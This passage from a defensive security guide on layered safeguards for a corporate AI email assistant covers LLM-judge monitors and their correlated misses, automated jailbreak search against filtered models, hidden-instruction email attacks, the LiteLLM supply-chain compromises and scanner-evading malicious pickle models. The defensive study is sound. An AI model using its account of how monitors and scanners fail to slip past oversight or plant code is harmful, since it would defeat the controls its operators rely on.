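Two judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that together they would miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. Pairing one of those judges with the pattern rules worked much better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. That pair missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

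Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers, which is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. Any two of the four main judges together were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if a judge refers it to a human. Counting referrals as stops lowers one judge's miss rate from 9.8% to 1.4%. The 9.8% figure applies to a company with nobody to read the referrals.

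Using judges from different vendors helped little, because judges from OpenAI and DeepSeek overlapped about as much as two from Anthropic. Improving a layer did not necessarily help either. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but stopped none of the actions that a team of three judges had let through.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the rules. They missed 53% of a set of cloud and identity attacks that they were not written for, and a layer that misses half of all attacks adds little, even if it is independent. On a set of dangerous commands from another research team, the rules and judges overlapped much more, about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang could not establish independence statistically even on the main set. The test also did not include anyone trying to get around the safeguards, and an attacker who knows a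 pattern can write an action that avoids it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested safeguards against attackers that adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training, and used a program to search for prompts that would make it answer harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model trained to classify such requests, stopped nearly everything and hid what the others contributed, so they also tested the remaining six without it. They attacked each of the six separately and estimated from the results that 47% of attacks would get past all of them. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The best of the six alone let through 65%. They also tested four pairs, and none let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

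The results are less contradictory than they appear. Several of the six safeguards stopped almost no adapted attacks, so adding them to another safeguard could help only a little. The safeguards also overlapped largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. This accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards on one AI model, but only 34% on a second with stronger safety training. The percentages for such old models are a poor guide to a current assistant, but the gap between the estimate and the result for the assembled stack is a good reason to test attacks on the full stack before trusting a calculation.

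Estimates also go out of date. Yang asked Anthropic's service for one version of its largest model and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only sign was a field in the log. Miss rates were quite different between versions of the judges, but the judges still overlapped with each other and not with the rules.

If the vendor's checker is another language model, the company should expect a result closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. A rule about where the assistant may send email is a better addition to the filter because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message.

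### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can send another email, and sending 100 costs almost nothing. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% chance and 100 tries, that is 63%. Even the best pair in the table, which lets through 1.6% of hard attacks, would have an 81% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent tries.

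Real attempts are seldom independent. A fixed rule gives the same result however many times an attacker sends the same email, so an attacker whose email is blocked has to try something new. But an attacker who can see which emails failed learns from them, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect the attacker. Suppose the company detects one failed try in 20 and then shuts the attacker out for good. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to about 17%. The same alarm would look weak in a test of single attacks. But this calculation overstates the alarm's benefit, because an outsider who loses one email address can open another.

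### Shared weaknesses in an AI stack

Covariance can come from the attacks themselves or from something that both layers depend on. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, but 1% of the time an attacker controls their shared login system and can switch off both. The joint miss rate is then about 2% instead of 1%. With five such layers, the independent misses shrink to one in 100,000, but the total never falls below the 1% from the login system. Beyond the first few layers, money spent on securing that login system does more good than money spent on another layer.

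The company should therefore look for what its layers have in common. Four shared dependencies deserve particular attention.

A company may use the same model for the assistant and the filter, or a filter trained from the assistant's model. Wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. Yang's results suggest that switching to another vendor's filter is only a partial remedy.

Several layers may rely on one identity provider, the service that confirms who each employee or program is. If the same login opens the gateway's settings, the approval screen for outgoing email and the security logs, someone who steals one administrator's login can turn off the filter, approve the message and delete the record. Administrators can use a separate login for the logs, so that the ordinary one cannot open them.

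Backups protect against an attacker who wipes the servers, but not against one who has taken over a cloud account that controls both the servers and the backups. A copy in a second account would survive if that account's credentials are not stored on the servers.

A digital signature lets a recipient check that a file came from the holder of a secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed. The company may check signatures on packages, container images, model files and its bill of materials, and use them to confirm that it has connected to the real model provider. If these five checks all use one algorithm, they are not independent safeguards, because someone who learns to forge its signatures can defeat all five.

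The last of these became less hypothetical on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are mathematical, not programming mistakes, so they were there all along. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and did not say whether the problem concerns signatures, encryption or both. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. But they brought forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits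 Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

At most a few people yet know which of the company's signatures are at risk, if any, but the company can record which algorithm each check uses and ask suppliers when they will switch. Moving everything to one new algorithm would recreate the shared weakness, and new algorithms fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. As an inexpensive second check, the company can pin files by hash. Someone who forges a supplier's signature then cannot replace a file whose hash the company has already recorded, unless the hash function is also broken.

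Whether two layers share a weakness depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's root name servers, which direct computers to the right part of the address system. Having thirteen servers in different places gives excellent protection against fire. If an attacker must guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all of them takes thirteen times the work. But if they all run software with the same flaw, an attacker who uses it to break into one can break into the rest with little extra effort.

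### Making a breach cheaper

Filters, checkers and alarms all lower the chance of a breach. Expected loss is that chance multiplied by the damage a breach does, so a layer that limits the damage can reduce expected loss more than any of them, even if it leaves the chance unchanged.

Suppose a hidden instruction has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year. If it succeeds, it would cost the company $2 million, because the assistant can search every mailbox and send the results anywhere, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the company restricts the assistant so that a successful attack would cost $200,000, the expected loss falls to $10,000, although the attack is just as likely to succeed. To achieve the same reduction with better filtering, the company would have to stop nine out of ten attacks that now get through. If the restriction fails in one out of 20 successful attacks, the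 expected loss rises to only $14,500.

Limits also remain more effective against a persistent attacker. If repeated attempts raise the chance of a breach from 5% to 63%, the expected loss is $126,000 with the restriction and $1.26 million without it. These figures assume one breach a year. An attacker who gets in every week can turn small losses into a large one, so the company still needs to detect breaches. If a single $2 million loss would close the business, the restriction is worth more than the difference in expected loss suggests.

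### Adding a layer or removing a component

Each layer has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms, the cost of ownership and the extra computing. For an agent, the extra computing also adds waiting time, since two model-based checks on every step of a ten-step task mean 20 more model calls.

Combined layers can raise more false alarms than separate tests suggest. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, Vicuna-7B alone refused 8% of the harmless requests. With all seven safeguards it refused 83%, including 23 requests out of 100 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, and together they disturbed it more than either did alone. Staff who meet that many refusals will look for another tool, probably one the company does not control.

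The most serious objection to adding layers is that each one is also new software to attack, as the Trivy scanner was. Its compromise exposed an access token and led to the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, Python's public package registry. A safeguard can also do harm without an attacker. The same month, LiteLLM reported that a bug in how it logged the results of some filters could copy API keys into its logs in plain text, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could have read them.

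This objection is a reason to choose layers carefully, and it applies to some more than others. Removing an account's permission to send email adds no code, whereas a scanner that reads every file and holds a publishing token adds a lot of code.

Sometimes removing a component is better than adding a layer. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered an attack that had put malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages into public registries. One of the Python packages was mistralai, which programs use to reach the French company Mistral's models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the LiteLLM gateway never installs or imports mistralai and instead sends requests to Mistral over the web with the same general-purpose library it uses for every other provider. The malware ran only when a program imported mistralai, so it never ran in LiteLLM.

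This protection did not depend on a scanner or alarm detecting the malware. Leaving out a package has a miss rate of zero against attacks on that package, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it protects only against those attacks, so it did not help LiteLLM in October, when the attackers took over its own build pipeline. Avoiding a package also means that LiteLLM's programmers must write and maintain the code it would have supplied, and their code can have its own bugs.

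A rough calculation can help compare adding a scanner with removing packages. Suppose a company's system has ten packages, each with a 1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, for a total risk of nearly 10%. A scanner that misses one malicious release in five reduces this to about 2%, but if the scanner has its own 1% chance of compromise, the total is about 3%. Removing seven of the packages also leaves about 3%, without the scanner's fees and false alarms, but the scanner is the better choice if the company needs all ten.

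In the assistant, the small model that sorts mail by urgency is an obvious candidate for removal. Removing it would also remove the inference server, the file from a stranger and the checks that both require. The company would then need another way to sort mail. Giving the job to the hosted model would send every incoming email to an outside provider, replacing one risk with another. A few fixed rules based on the sender and the subject line would sort less well but need neither model.

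## Admitting software packages and protecting the build pipeline

Most of the code behind the company's assistant is third-party. Every month the build pipeline downloads new container images of LiteLLM and vLLM, combines them with the company's own program and installs the result on servers that hold the company's credentials. An attacker can get onto those servers by tampering with a package before the company downloads it, or by taking over the pipeline.

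LiteLLM and vLLM have their own build pipelines, which download packages from other projects, so much the same protections work for the company and its suppliers. LiteLLM's experience in 2026 is an unusually good test of these protections. In March, attackers stole its publishing credentials and uploaded two malicious versions. Its developers then rebuilt the pipeline with many of the controls that security specialists recommend, but in October attackers used the rebuilt pipeline to publish a third malicious version.

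### Pinning and waiting

Python's standard installer, pip, fetches the newest version of a package unless the developer pins a specific one. The strictest pins also record the hash of every file. On each installation, pip computes the hash of the download and stops if it differs from the recorded one. If an attacker publishes a new version or replaces the file behind an old one, pip will not install it until someone at the company changes the pin.

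Many developers pin to a tag instead, which is a label such as "v1.2" attached to one state of the code or to one container image. This is much weaker, because whoever controls a project can usually move its tags. On 19 March 2026 attackers moved the tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs the Trivy security scanner inside a build pipeline. Trend Micro (2026) reports that they pointed 76 of its 77 release tags at malicious code, while Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) gives 75 of 76. A pipeline that used one of those tags ran the malicious code the next time it started, even though nobody had edited its configuration.

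Pinning a package by its hash guarantees that the company gets the same file every time, but it doesn't help if the file was already malicious when someone pinned it. Pins also have to cover everything the pipeline runs. In March, LiteLLM had pinned the packages in its container image but not the scanner its pipeline used to look for flaws.

A company that pins packages is at risk mainly when it updates, because an update replaces a known file with a new one. Waiting before installing any new release reduces that risk, and some installers, such as uv, can enforce the wait automatically. Waiting works because registries usually remove a malicious release soon after someone recognises it. PyPI quarantined the March versions after about 40 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the October package was available for an hour and 44 minutes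 and the container images for about two and a half hours. A one-day wait would have kept out all of them.

If a company neither pinned package versions nor waited before adopting new releases, its exposure depended on when and how often its pipeline fetched packages. A pipeline that fetched the newest LiteLLM package once a day, at a random time, had about a 7% chance of picking up October's malware, while one that fetched it every hour was certain to pick it up.

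The October attack suggests that malware can still be discovered if everybody waits before installing new releases. Several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). That is too fast for victims to have noticed something odd and reported it, so automated scanning of new releases is the more likely explanation. But the package stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half, so the wait has to be long enough for malware to be removed as well as detected.

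A patient attacker can keep malicious code hidden for longer than a short waiting period. In 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, about five weeks after it first appeared in a public release. Waiting may also fail if an attacker moves an existing version tag to malicious code and the installer goes by the date of the original release.

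### Isolated stages and short-lived credentials

If a pipeline tests, scans, builds and publishes in one environment, a malicious library in the tests can read the publishing credentials. Isolation gives each stage its own temporary environment and only the credentials it needs. The library can still falsify the test results, but it can't publish anything.

A compromised build stage can still hide malicious code in the package that the publishing stage uploads. Isolation also depends on who can edit the pipeline's instructions, because an attacker who can rewrite them can add a step to any stage that has the credentials.

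Trusted publishing goes further by removing the permanent publishing credential. The project's owner first tells PyPI which repository (the store of a project's code and its history) and which release workflow (a file of instructions for the pipeline) may publish the package. When the workflow runs on GitHub, which here hosts the code and runs the pipeline, GitHub issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity, and the workflow passes it to PyPI. PyPI checks the statement against the registered repository and workflow, then returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. A thief who copies the pipeline's stored secrets will not find a PyPI credential among them if the project has deleted its old ones.

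PyPI's check covers only the workflow's identity, not the code in the package. An attacker who can edit and start the workflow gets a valid token through the normal process.

### Approval by a second person

A project can require one person to start a release and another to approve it, and can apply a similar rule to code changes. A single stolen account or dishonest employee is then not enough to release malicious code. On GitHub, projects do this partly through branch protection, which controls who may change the official version of the code and whose approval they need.

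Two-person approval fails if an attacker steals two accounts or if an approver approves without checking. A more basic weakness is that an administrator can usually switch the rule off. Unless switching it off also takes two people, the rule is no stronger than the protection of the administrators' own accounts.

The company has to apply this to itself, since its build pipeline came first in the ranking by reach. If three of its developers have administrator rights on the code-hosting account because that was convenient during setup, an attacker who takes over any one of their accounts could get around every approval rule the company has written. It takes very little effort to give each developer an ordinary account for daily work and keep the administrator account for the rare occasions that need it.

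### Signatures and provenance

A package signature lets users detect a fake package uploaded by an attacker who has stolen the registry password but not the private signing key. It protects only users who check it with the matching public key. LiteLLM recommends fetching its public key from a specific commit, a version of the code identified by a hash, because fetching it by tag would rely on the repository's tag protection rules.

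A stored signing key can be stolen. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored key with keyless signing. The pipeline proves its identity to a certificate authority, much as in trusted publishing, and receives a certificate that names the workflow and is valid for a few minutes. It then signs the image and discards the key, and a public log records the signature. To check a December version, users confirm that the signer was the release workflow on the main branch of a repository called project-releaser, according to instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026). This shows users which workflow produced the image, but not whether the instructions in that workflow were the ones LiteLLM's developers had written.

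A provenance attestation is a signed statement that gives the hash of a package, the repository and commit of its source code, and the service and workflow that built it. The Open Source Security Foundation's SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on the attestation.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
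| 1 | The publisher provides a record of how it built the package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Changing the package or its record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Forging the record from inside a build |

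These levels measure the reliability of the build record, not the source code. A level 3 record can accurately show that a secure build service built a package from a malicious repository. To benefit from the record, the company has to specify in advance which repository each package should come from and have its pipeline reject anything else. SLSA has a separate track for source code, whose highest level requires a second person to review changes.

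### March 2026: a scanner with access to publishing credentials

The March attack on LiteLLM began with the Trivy scanner. According to Trend Micro, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole the token of aqua-bot, an account for automated tasks. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, disclosed this on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once. It later said the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to move the trivy-action tags. According to Boost Security Labs, the group also published a poisoned version of the scanner, 0.69.4, on GitHub and in container registries.

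LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes of the incident that followed. First, the team had not pinned Trivy, so the pipeline ran a compromised copy. Second, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment. Third, that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. Any program running there could read those credentials, including Trivy, which needed to read the code it scanned but had no use for publishing credentials.

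On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. Both contained a program that stole credentials from the computers it ran on. Anyone who installed LiteLLM with pip that day without pinning the version was at risk, as was anyone who installed another package that pulled in LiteLLM unpinned.

Users of the official container image were not affected because its build pinned its dependencies and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. The company's assistant uses that image, so it would have been safe in March, though the company might not have known why.

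The attackers had not changed LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so the malicious packages did not match it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, warns about this kind of mismatch. Its advice, as the AI company Arthur (2026) summarises it, includes pinning with hashes, trusted publishing and comparing a package with its source before using it. To check older releases, LiteLLM's team downloaded the published file for each version from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, computed its hash, searched it for signs of the attack and compared its contents with the corresponding commit. The team found all of them clean. A company could automate much of this for its few most important packages. Comparing packages with their source is harder when they contain compiled code, because two legitimate builds of the same source may differ.

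LiteLLM paused its releases and started to rebuild the pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff describe these changes, some already complete when they wrote and others planned:

- pinning the add-ons in its GitHub workflows and the rest of the pipeline's dependencies, with a waiting period before upgrades;
- separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing;
- trusted publishing for PyPI, and temporary tokens for GitHub's container registry;
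- signatures on releases, made with a tool called Cosign;
- the removal of about 6,000 open branches (parallel versions of the code), which attackers could have abused;
- zizmor, a tool that searches workflows for unpinned dependencies and leaked credentials.

The new pipeline produced its first release on 30 March. The isolated environments were in use by April, according to Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) in *April Townhall Updates*. By October, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases also went through a private repository, nobody could change a container image's tag after publication, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

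These changes deal with all three March causes. A compromised scanner in the new pipeline would have had no PyPI credential in its environment. The team had less protection against someone who already controlled its GitHub accounts.

### October 2026: the hardened pipeline publishes malware

On 21 October, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with a credential-stealing program inside. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

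*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrongly believed that the attacker had got into an internal LiteLLM server, perhaps through a recently repaired flaw, and had copied GitHub tokens from its logs. Much of the press coverage repeated this account, which LiteLLM replaced with Jensen and Wang's analysis two days later.

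On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code changes and proposed them on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a file on GitHub does not make the keys in it safe, because someone may already have copied them and the old version can remain available to anyone with its address.

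More than four months later, on 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed permission to propose changes, which a special account with narrow rights could have provided, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave control of every repository. The owner's two-factor login did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this type of token after the second factor and does not ask the holder to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions.

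The attacker spent part of the next 11 days collecting more credentials. They added workflows to branches of internal repositories and ran them to extract the secrets the pipeline made available there, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Isolation between stages did not prevent this, because the attacker was writing the stages. The pipeline should not have had access to engineers' personal tokens, and a rule that gives secrets only to reviewed code would at least have forced the attacker to change a setting first.

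With three identities, the attacker then tried to change the repository that controls releases so that it would build LiteLLM from a different source. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off and pushed the change through without approval. Jensen and Wang call this the "noisier approach" because it left conspicuous traces in GitHub's records, but the team did not discover the attack until the release was public.

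The new source was a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real one, BerriAI/litellm, only by the hyphen. A person skimming the release instructions could easily miss the difference. The official source code of version 1.107.0 remained clean.

After altering the instructions, the attacker still needed one more approval to publish. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to deliver bug fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the original rule anyway, so the team's change mainly made the attack less noticeable.

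LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. A week later it published *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses why the March hardening failed to prevent the second attack and what the company is doing about it. LiteLLM introduced keyless signing in November. It also announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version.

### Which controls would have broken each chain

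| Control | March: stolen credentials, upload straight to PyPI | October: hijacked pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM pins its scanner by hash | Yes; the compromised scanner never runs | No effect |
| Isolated pipeline stages | Yes; the scanner cannot read publishing credentials | No; the attacker could rewrite the stages |
| Trusted publishing | Yes, if LiteLLM has deleted its old PyPI credentials | No; the real pipeline uploaded the package |
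| Approval from a locked device | No; the upload bypassed the pipeline | Only if an owner cannot switch off the rule |
| Signing | Yes, for users who check, if the signing key is out of the scanner's reach | No; the signature was genuine |
| Users compare the recorded source with the expected one | Yes; the attackers have no valid record to show | Yes, for the container image; the name has an extra hyphen |
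| Full revocation of exposed credentials | Probably; Trivy's attackers used credentials that still worked | Yes; the master key no longer opens anything |
| A narrow token for the agent platform | No effect | Probably; without an owner's token, the restrictions on the release repository hold |
| Users pin LiteLLM by hash | Yes | Yes |
| Users wait one day | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for March slightly overstate how much the controls would have helped. A "yes" means that a control would have stopped the attack as it happened, but an attacker who is blocked may try another method. If LiteLLM had isolated its scanner, for instance, TeamPCP might have targeted the build step. The October attacker did change methods in response to the approval rule.

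On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's later account suggests that the controls were not independent, because branch protection, the release approval and the choice of source code all depended on the settings of one GitHub organisation, which an owner's token could change. The signature then covered whatever the pipeline built. A third approver on GitHub would have added very little protection.

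LiteLLM could not easily have done without an owner, since somebody has to be able to repair a broken configuration. But it could have made the owner's account much harder to steal, above all by keeping the account's token out of an experimental system. It could also have added a check outside the owner's control, such as approval through a separate service with its own login and its own record of the correct source.

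The last two rows of the table are the most useful for the assistant's company because they do not depend on anything LiteLLM does. An attacker with full control of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation cannot change a hash in a file the company keeps or shorten the company's waiting period. Comparing an image's recorded source with the expected one has some of the same advantage. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the October container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. If the company's pipeline had required an exact match with BerriAI/litellm, it would have rejected the image without anyone having to notice the extra hyphen. But the check would have worked only because the attacker used a different repository. The owner's token also gave the attacker access to the real one, and if they had put the malware there, the record would have matched. They may have avoided the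 real repository because more people watch it.

A valid signature proves only which process produced a package. That would have been useful to know in March, because the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's process, but in October the process itself was malicious, so users who checked the signature would still have installed the malware. Keyless signing would probably not have changed the outcome. The December check described above confirms that the signature came from the release workflow in project-releaser, which appears to be the repository whose restrictions the attacker switched off. Keyless signing is still better than using a stored key, which an attacker could steal and use to sign more packages later.

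So the company should treat a missing or invalid signature as a reason to reject a package, but still run the other checks and wait the full period when the signature is valid.

### Waiting and patching

Pinning versions and delaying updates can block security fixes as well as malware. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin a known safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier", which did not contain the malware. A month later, it disclosed a serious flaw in how the gateway checks its users' keys, present in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A company that pinned v1.82.6 in March and never revisited the pin would have kept running vulnerable software after a fix was available.

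Whether to wait before installing a release depends on what it repairs. Suppose one LiteLLM release in 1,000 is malicious and PyPI always removes it within a day. Waiting a day then avoids a 0.1% chance of compromise. If the release repairs a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance per day of using against the company, waiting adds ten times as much risk as it removes, and the company should install the update immediately. Either kind of compromise would expose the gateway's keys, so the damage would be similar. If a firewall blocks everyone except the assistant from reaching the gateway, the daily risk might be only 0.02%, and waiting becomes the better choice. These probabilities are invented, and a real team will not know them within a factor of ten. The calculation still shows why one fixed waiting period for every release is a poor rule, and why a team that has restricted access to its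 servers can wait more safely.

Longer waits also bring diminishing returns. Waiting one day would have been enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks. Waiting six more days adds protection against malware that takes longer to find, which seems to be less common, but each extra day delays the fix for a known flaw as much as the first day did. A week's wait is reasonable for routine updates but hard to justify for security fixes.

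The case for patching quickly has become stronger. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers can use AI agents to compare a published patch with the old code, work out what the flaw was and attack systems that have not yet updated. In response, LiteLLM has offered a private registry since 12 November that distributes patches for the most severe flaws before their public release. Organisations that use it can update while the flaw is still secret, and open-source users receive the patch later.

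This arrangement helps with the blueprint problem, but it weakens one of the main reasons for trusting a short wait. Security companies caught the October malware within minutes because anyone could download it. They may be unable to download a private release, so a malicious one could go unnoticed for longer. The October attack did not affect customers on LiteLLM's existing private version, but that is only weak evidence that a private registry would withstand an attacker who targeted it. A company that uses early repairs should still pin them by hash and check where they came from.

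When the company installs a fix without waiting, it can use other checks instead. It can confirm in the project's security notice that the version exists and fixes the flaw. Its pipeline can compare the package's recorded source with the expected one, and the package itself with the code on GitHub. It can then run the new version for an hour on a disposable machine that holds no real credentials, and watch for connections to unfamiliar addresses. The October malware started whenever Python did, even if nobody ran LiteLLM, so such a trial would have had a good chance of exposing it. A trial would miss malware that stays inactive for the first day.

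Ordinary bugs cause a different problem. In July, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a feature that saves money by reusing earlier work, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Version 1.91.2 fixed the bug on 10 July. A company that always installed the newest release at least seven days old could have installed a faulty version just after that, because the fix was still too new and projects often leave releases in the registry if they are faulty but not malicious. To avoid this, someone at the company has to read the release notes, or the pipeline has to skip versions that a later one has corrected.

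Suppliers face the same pressure to move quickly. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October because customers wanted fixes sooner, and the company could easily relax its own rules during a busy week. It is safer for the team to write and test an emergency procedure in advance, with a named second approver available at short notice, than to invent an exception under pressure. Any exception made under this procedure should expire automatically.

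Under the resulting policy, the assistant's build pipeline pins LiteLLM, vLLM and every tool it runs, including its scanners, by hash. Routine updates wait a week, and urgent repairs go through the emergency procedure. Publishing credentials are temporary, and no stage can read another stage's. The pipeline rejects any LiteLLM image whose signature or recorded source does not match the company's list.

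The mail connector doesn't fit this policy. Its one developer probably publishes no signatures or provenance records, and few security companies are likely to scan its releases, so waiting a week may accomplish nothing. But the program is small, so the company can keep its own copy of the source code, build the connector from that, and have a developer read the changes in each update before accepting it. This would be impractical for vLLM, which changes too quickly, but for a connector of a few hundred lines it may take an afternoon.

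## Admitting models and data from outside

The stranger who uploaded the company's email-sorting model may have added harmful code that would run as soon as the inference server loaded the file, or may have trained the model to misjudge certain emails. Safer file formats and malware scanners help against the harmful code but not against the malicious training. The company needs separate checks for that, and because those checks are weak, it also needs to tightly limit what the model can affect.

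### Why loading a model can run a program

Loading a model file can run malicious code, even though weights are only numbers and a program should be able to read them without running anything else. The danger comes mostly from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the main software library for developing models, adopted pickle for its model files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of these instructions make Python import and call a function. Many models need this because they contain structures more complicated than a table of numbers. But the file can name almost any function, including the one that runs operating-system commands, so a malicious file can do whatever the program that loads it can do.

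Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. It stores the weights and has no instruction for calling a function. Converting a pickle file to safetensors therefore removes any code, but it keeps the weights and any harmful behaviour trained into them.

Many popular models still use pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file in March 2025. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle copy beside the new file, so the company has to specify which file its server loads.

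Recent versions of PyTorch open pickle files with a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions, but it can't load every model. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model it can't load. Some libraries switch the restricted loader off so that their users' models keep working. The researchers' tool, PickleBall, reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test but failed to load a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

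### What scanners miss

Many scanners check pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. Python has many functions that look harmless but call a dangerous one internally, and no list covers them all. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 133 of these functions that an attacker could use, and the best of four scanners missed 89% of them. They also found 22 routes by which popular AI libraries load pickle data. All the scanners missed 19 of these routes.

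*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) describes a larger test. The researchers hid malicious code in 1,000 popular models in three new ways. They ran five open-source tools on the altered models, 3,000 harmless models and 85 malicious models that an earlier study had collected from Hugging Face.

| Tool | Method | New attacks caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) | Known malware caught (of 85) |
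|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Fickling | Flags functions not on a safe list | 3,000 | 2,834 | 85 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses functions not on a safe list | 2,039 | 54 | 85 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 | 63 |

Across all five tools, 48.5% of the checks on the new attacks missed, but the tools differ in which attacks they catch. PickleScan recognises almost all the old malware and none of the new, while ModelTracer catches much more of the new and less of the old. A company that runs both gets two layers with different weak spots. Fickling has a perfect detection score but is not useful in practice, because it also flags 94% of harmless models. The restricted loader stopped two of the new methods every time, but it stopped only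 39 of the 1,000 models that disguised malicious code as a function on its safe list. Samples made this way also passed all five scanners on Hugging Face.

The researchers designed these attacks to get past scanners, so the results apply to skilled attackers rather than to typical malicious uploads. Malicious uploads also seem to be rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 Hugging Face models (roughly one in 8,000) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). Both counts are too low if the detectors missed as much as the table suggests.

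### Code and instructions outside the weights

A model in safetensors format can still come with a Python script. Developers of unusual models supply one to tell the loading software how to use the weights. If the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, the script runs with the user's full privileges. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such custom code, 1.74% of 2.1 million. The usual model scanners inspect the saved model but not these scripts, and none of the five platforms in the study fully isolates the scripts when they run. Some developers in online discussions thought trust_remote_code only allowed the software to read a model's description.

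A search for known malware patterns matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most matches came from a rule that detects a 3D graphics file format, so the study doesn't show that many of these scripts are malicious. When choosing its sorting model, the company can refuse any model that needs a script, since more than 98% of models don't.

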